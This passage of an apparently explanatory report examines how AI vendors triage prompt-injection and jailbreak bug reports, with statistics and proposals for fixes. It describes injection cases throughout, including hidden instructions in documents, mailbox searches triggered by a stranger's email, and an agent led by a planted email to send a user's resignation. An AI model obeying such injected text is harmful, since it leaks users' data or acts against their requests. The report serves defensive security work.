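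The distinction between safety and security works better for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. That argument doesn't apply when a stranger attacks a user's assistant by email.

### Known to whom?

A vendor can reasonably refuse to pay for a report of a known issue, because a second report usually adds little new information and paying for it would encourage people to copy each other. But customers can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Måløy made this argument in En Klype Salt, and published a general description of the Word attack while it still worked. Google at least warned developers by publishing a list of known issues in Antigravity.

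"Known issue" is a weak reason for closing a report unless the vendor gives a date for the fix, because a vendor can know about a flaw for a long time without fixing it. It is also the wrong reason if the planned fix wouldn't stop the new attack. Microsoft handled this well when Måløy sent the second version of the Word attack, opening a separate case even though both versions used hidden instructions in a document.

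Repeated reports can also show how easy a flaw is to find. If five people independently report the same leak in a month, an attacker could probably find it too. The vendor then has reason to raise the flaw's priority, even if it pays only the first person to report it.

### If injection can't be eliminated

Officials and vendors broadly agree that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel both hold this view, and OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI might benefit if users expect less protection, while Fogel works for Pillar Security, a security company that might benefit from fear of attacks. Their agreement is more convincing because their interests differ and because the British agency sells neither assistants nor defenses.

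A vendor can fairly conclude that a report adds little if it shows only that a model followed hidden text, but an open route for stealing data still matters because any successful injection may be able to use it. Suppose training reduces the injection success rate to one in 1,000, and an attacker sends 5,000 emails. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. If the vendor completely blocks the route, the chance of theft through it is zero, however many emails arrive.

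David C reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Developers can fix the conventional version of this flaw. But David C considers language models "inherently confusable", and therefore advises using safeguards that don't depend on the model to limit what the system can do. One simple rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. After reading the stranger's newsletter, Dana's assistant could then do only what the stranger could, so it couldn't search her mailbox.

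David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. A vendor should consider that possibility before closing a report as infeasible to fix. The vendor could disable the feature for sensitive data or at least warn customers.

Fogel also recommended limiting what a hijacked agent can do. According to Poireault, Fogel cited Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of the lethal trifecta's three properties in a session unless a human approves. But in some attacks Fogel described, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to run everything the attack needed. Attackers similarly used lists of trusted domains to get data out of ChatGPT and Copilot.

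OpenAI puts more emphasis on training. For its Atlas browser, it built an automated attacker that tries an injection in a simulator and uses the agent's response to improve the next attempt. In one test, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI used attacks like this to train a new version of the agent.

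OpenAI says prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. It does have a deterministic rule for web addresses, which it describes as one layer of defense. That rule wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, because the agent used an email tool the user wanted it to have. Vendors therefore need to count harmful actions and damaging false answers as concrete harm, along with stolen data.

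Requiring proof of harm also shifts work to researchers. Johann Rehberger had to build a complete data theft exploit before Microsoft opened a case on invisible characters. The requirement makes sense as a condition for payment, but less so as a condition for investigating, because the vendor knows which data and tools its assistant can reach and may recognize the danger before an outsider can demonstrate it.

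### What triage teams are up against

A triage team can test a valid prompt injection several times and never see it work. If the chance of success is *p* on each independent try, the number of tries needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Success rate | Tries needed | Chance that three tries all fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
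| 50 percent | 5 | 13 percent |
| 20 percent | 14 | 51 percent |
| 5 percent | 59 | 86 percent |

Five tries are enough to check an attack that just meets OpenAI's 50 percent threshold. But an attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time, so three failed attempts are poor evidence that it doesn't work.

Triage teams also have many more reports to test. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, relays figures from Joe Miller's conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42 percent and fallen to 24 percent. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported flaw doesn't exist, so 2,400 such reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, roughly the working time of 15 people.

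These second-hand figures appear to cover all Microsoft products. They are also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's (2026) April statement that it processes "thousands" of reports a year, since the rate Ellis gives would amount to about 120,000. Much of the increase may have come after April, or the two figures may count different things. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* puts the number of reports eligible for a reward at 2,531 in the year to June 2026, with a sharp rise in AI-driven reports in the second half of that year.

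Other programs had similar trouble. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says submissions to Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's reports, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March. Most were false positives or low-quality AI-generated findings. That month, according to CSO Online (2026), Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source program, such as a patch the project had already accepted. This evidently wasn't enough to prevent the pause in October. None of these figures separates reports about prompt injection from other reports.

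AI can also improve the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bounty on February 1, 2026, because of junk submissions. They returned to HackerOne in March, and *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes the reports since then as more numerous and better. Cato used AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws in Copilot. A vendor that rejected reports because AI had helped write them would miss real flaws.

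Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, thinks wrongly closing a report is much worse than wasting an hour on a bad one. The vendor loses the chance to fix the flaw, the researcher may stop sending it reports, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. Suppose checking a report takes an engineer an hour, which costs $150, and one plausible report in 100 is real. Finding a real flaw then costs $15,000 on average, so checking every plausible report is worthwhile if missing a real flaw would cost more than that on average, which a leak of company email easily could.

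Heavy workloads explain some mistakes in handling reports, but they don't make a flawed product safe. Microsoft said in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that it was using AI and automation to handle more reports but was not changing its bug bar. That is the right approach, because the number of reports in a queue doesn't affect how serious any one of them is.

### Gaps in the public record

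Most of the public information about how vendors handled these reports comes from the researchers who sent them. Many of those researchers work for companies that sell AI security products, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger and the vendor's failures. They have less reason to invent dates or results, since the vendor could contradict them. Google confirmed Noma's description of GeminiJack, for example, and OpenAI confirmed PromptArmor's report. The researchers' descriptions of attacks are therefore generally more reliable than their claims that an attack was the first of its kind or that a product would have stopped it.

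Unpublished cases are a bigger problem. Researchers may not publish an ordinary fix, and some give up after a rejection. Suppose a vendor correctly fixes 900 of 1,000 valid flaws and wrongly closes reports of the other 100. If researchers publish half of the wrong closures but only one in 20 of the fixes, the public sees 50 wrong closures and 45 fixes. More than half of the published cases are then errors, although the vendor mishandled only 10 percent of the valid flaws.

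The bias could also run the other way, because outsiders can't count unpublished rejections. The vendors' totals don't settle the matter. VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025* says Google's AI event in Tokyo produced more than 70 reports, but that figure doesn't show how many Google rejected or why.

Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 incidents from one such database and warned that the database may omit technical flaws because the vendor fixed them quietly or nobody detected the attacker. Content problems such as misinformation are more visible, so they get more press coverage.

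Outsiders also can't check a vendor's statement that no customer was affected. A vendor that found no evidence of exploitation may have searched its records thoroughly, or it may have kept too few records to find any. A useful statement would give the period searched, the type of record and what would have counted as a sign of theft.

The survey covers only what vendors promise about response times, so it gives no industry average against which to judge the 63 days Google took to fix its browsing leak or the months OpenAI took to deal with ZombieAgent. Among policies that mentioned AI, 65 percent included a commitment on response times, compared with 31 percent of the others. Some promised a response within 90 days, while others said only "as soon as possible".

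### Proposals for better triage

A shared severity scale would let researchers and customers compare decisions across vendors. The survey found that four of the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports had their own severity systems for AI flaws. But a scale can't remove disagreements about judgment, as the different CVSS scores for EchoLeak show, and the same flaw can matter more in a product that reads company mail than in one that doesn't. Vendors might find it easier to agree on the facts that every assessment should record:

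- the number of attempts and successes
- the data and tools the attacker could reach
- the actions the victim had to take
- whether the effect lasted into later conversations

Microsoft could still rate a leak differently from Google, but readers could then see whether the two companies disagreed about the facts or only about how much those facts mattered.

Vendors could also publish their reasons for closing reports. The main objection is that a detailed explanation might show attackers a flaw that still works. This is a serious concern for duplicates and known issues, but it is much harder to argue for reports the vendor closed as harmless. A vendor could publish how many reports it closed for each reason and describe the types of attack without the working text, as Måløy did. The researcher who filed a report should get a more specific answer, including the status of the original report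 if theirs is a duplicate.

Letting researchers appeal to the vendor's own staff would help with mistakes like the one in PromptArmor's case. Bugcrowd's staff closed PromptArmor's report, and OpenAI reopened it 49 days later, only after PromptArmor had published. An appeal might have made publication unnecessary.

But appeals take time to review too, and with AI they take almost no effort to write. If researchers appealed half of the 2,400 monthly reports in which Microsoft finds nothing to fix, and each appeal took an hour to review, staff would need another 1,200 hours a month. Microsoft already limits researchers to one re-review. A vendor could also prioritize appeals that include a recording of private data reaching an outside server, or of an agent doing something its user didn't request. This would disadvantage researchers who found a real weakness but couldn't build the whole attack,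 so vendors should use it only to decide which appeals to review first, not which to allow.

Some programs instead limit submissions from people with little reputation or from those who use AI. Ellis accepts this as a temporary measure but would rather give researchers better education and tools in the long term, because a real flaw is a risk whoever finds it. For prompt injection, a vendor could provide test accounts containing fake secrets and automatically run each submitted email 20 times. An attack that works one time in five would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in those 20 runs. The system would cost money to run, and attackers could use it to improve their emails, so the vendor would have to limit who could use it and how often.

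Many assistants rely on a model made by another company, so Piao and colleagues recommend that the assistant's vendor either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers where to send them. Microsoft's second attempt to fix the Word attack, for example, was to switch to a newer OpenAI model. But a model developer may be unable to reproduce an attack without the assistant's tools and data, and each company may then expect the other to fix it. The vendor whose customers are at risk should therefore keep its own report open until the attack stops working in its product.
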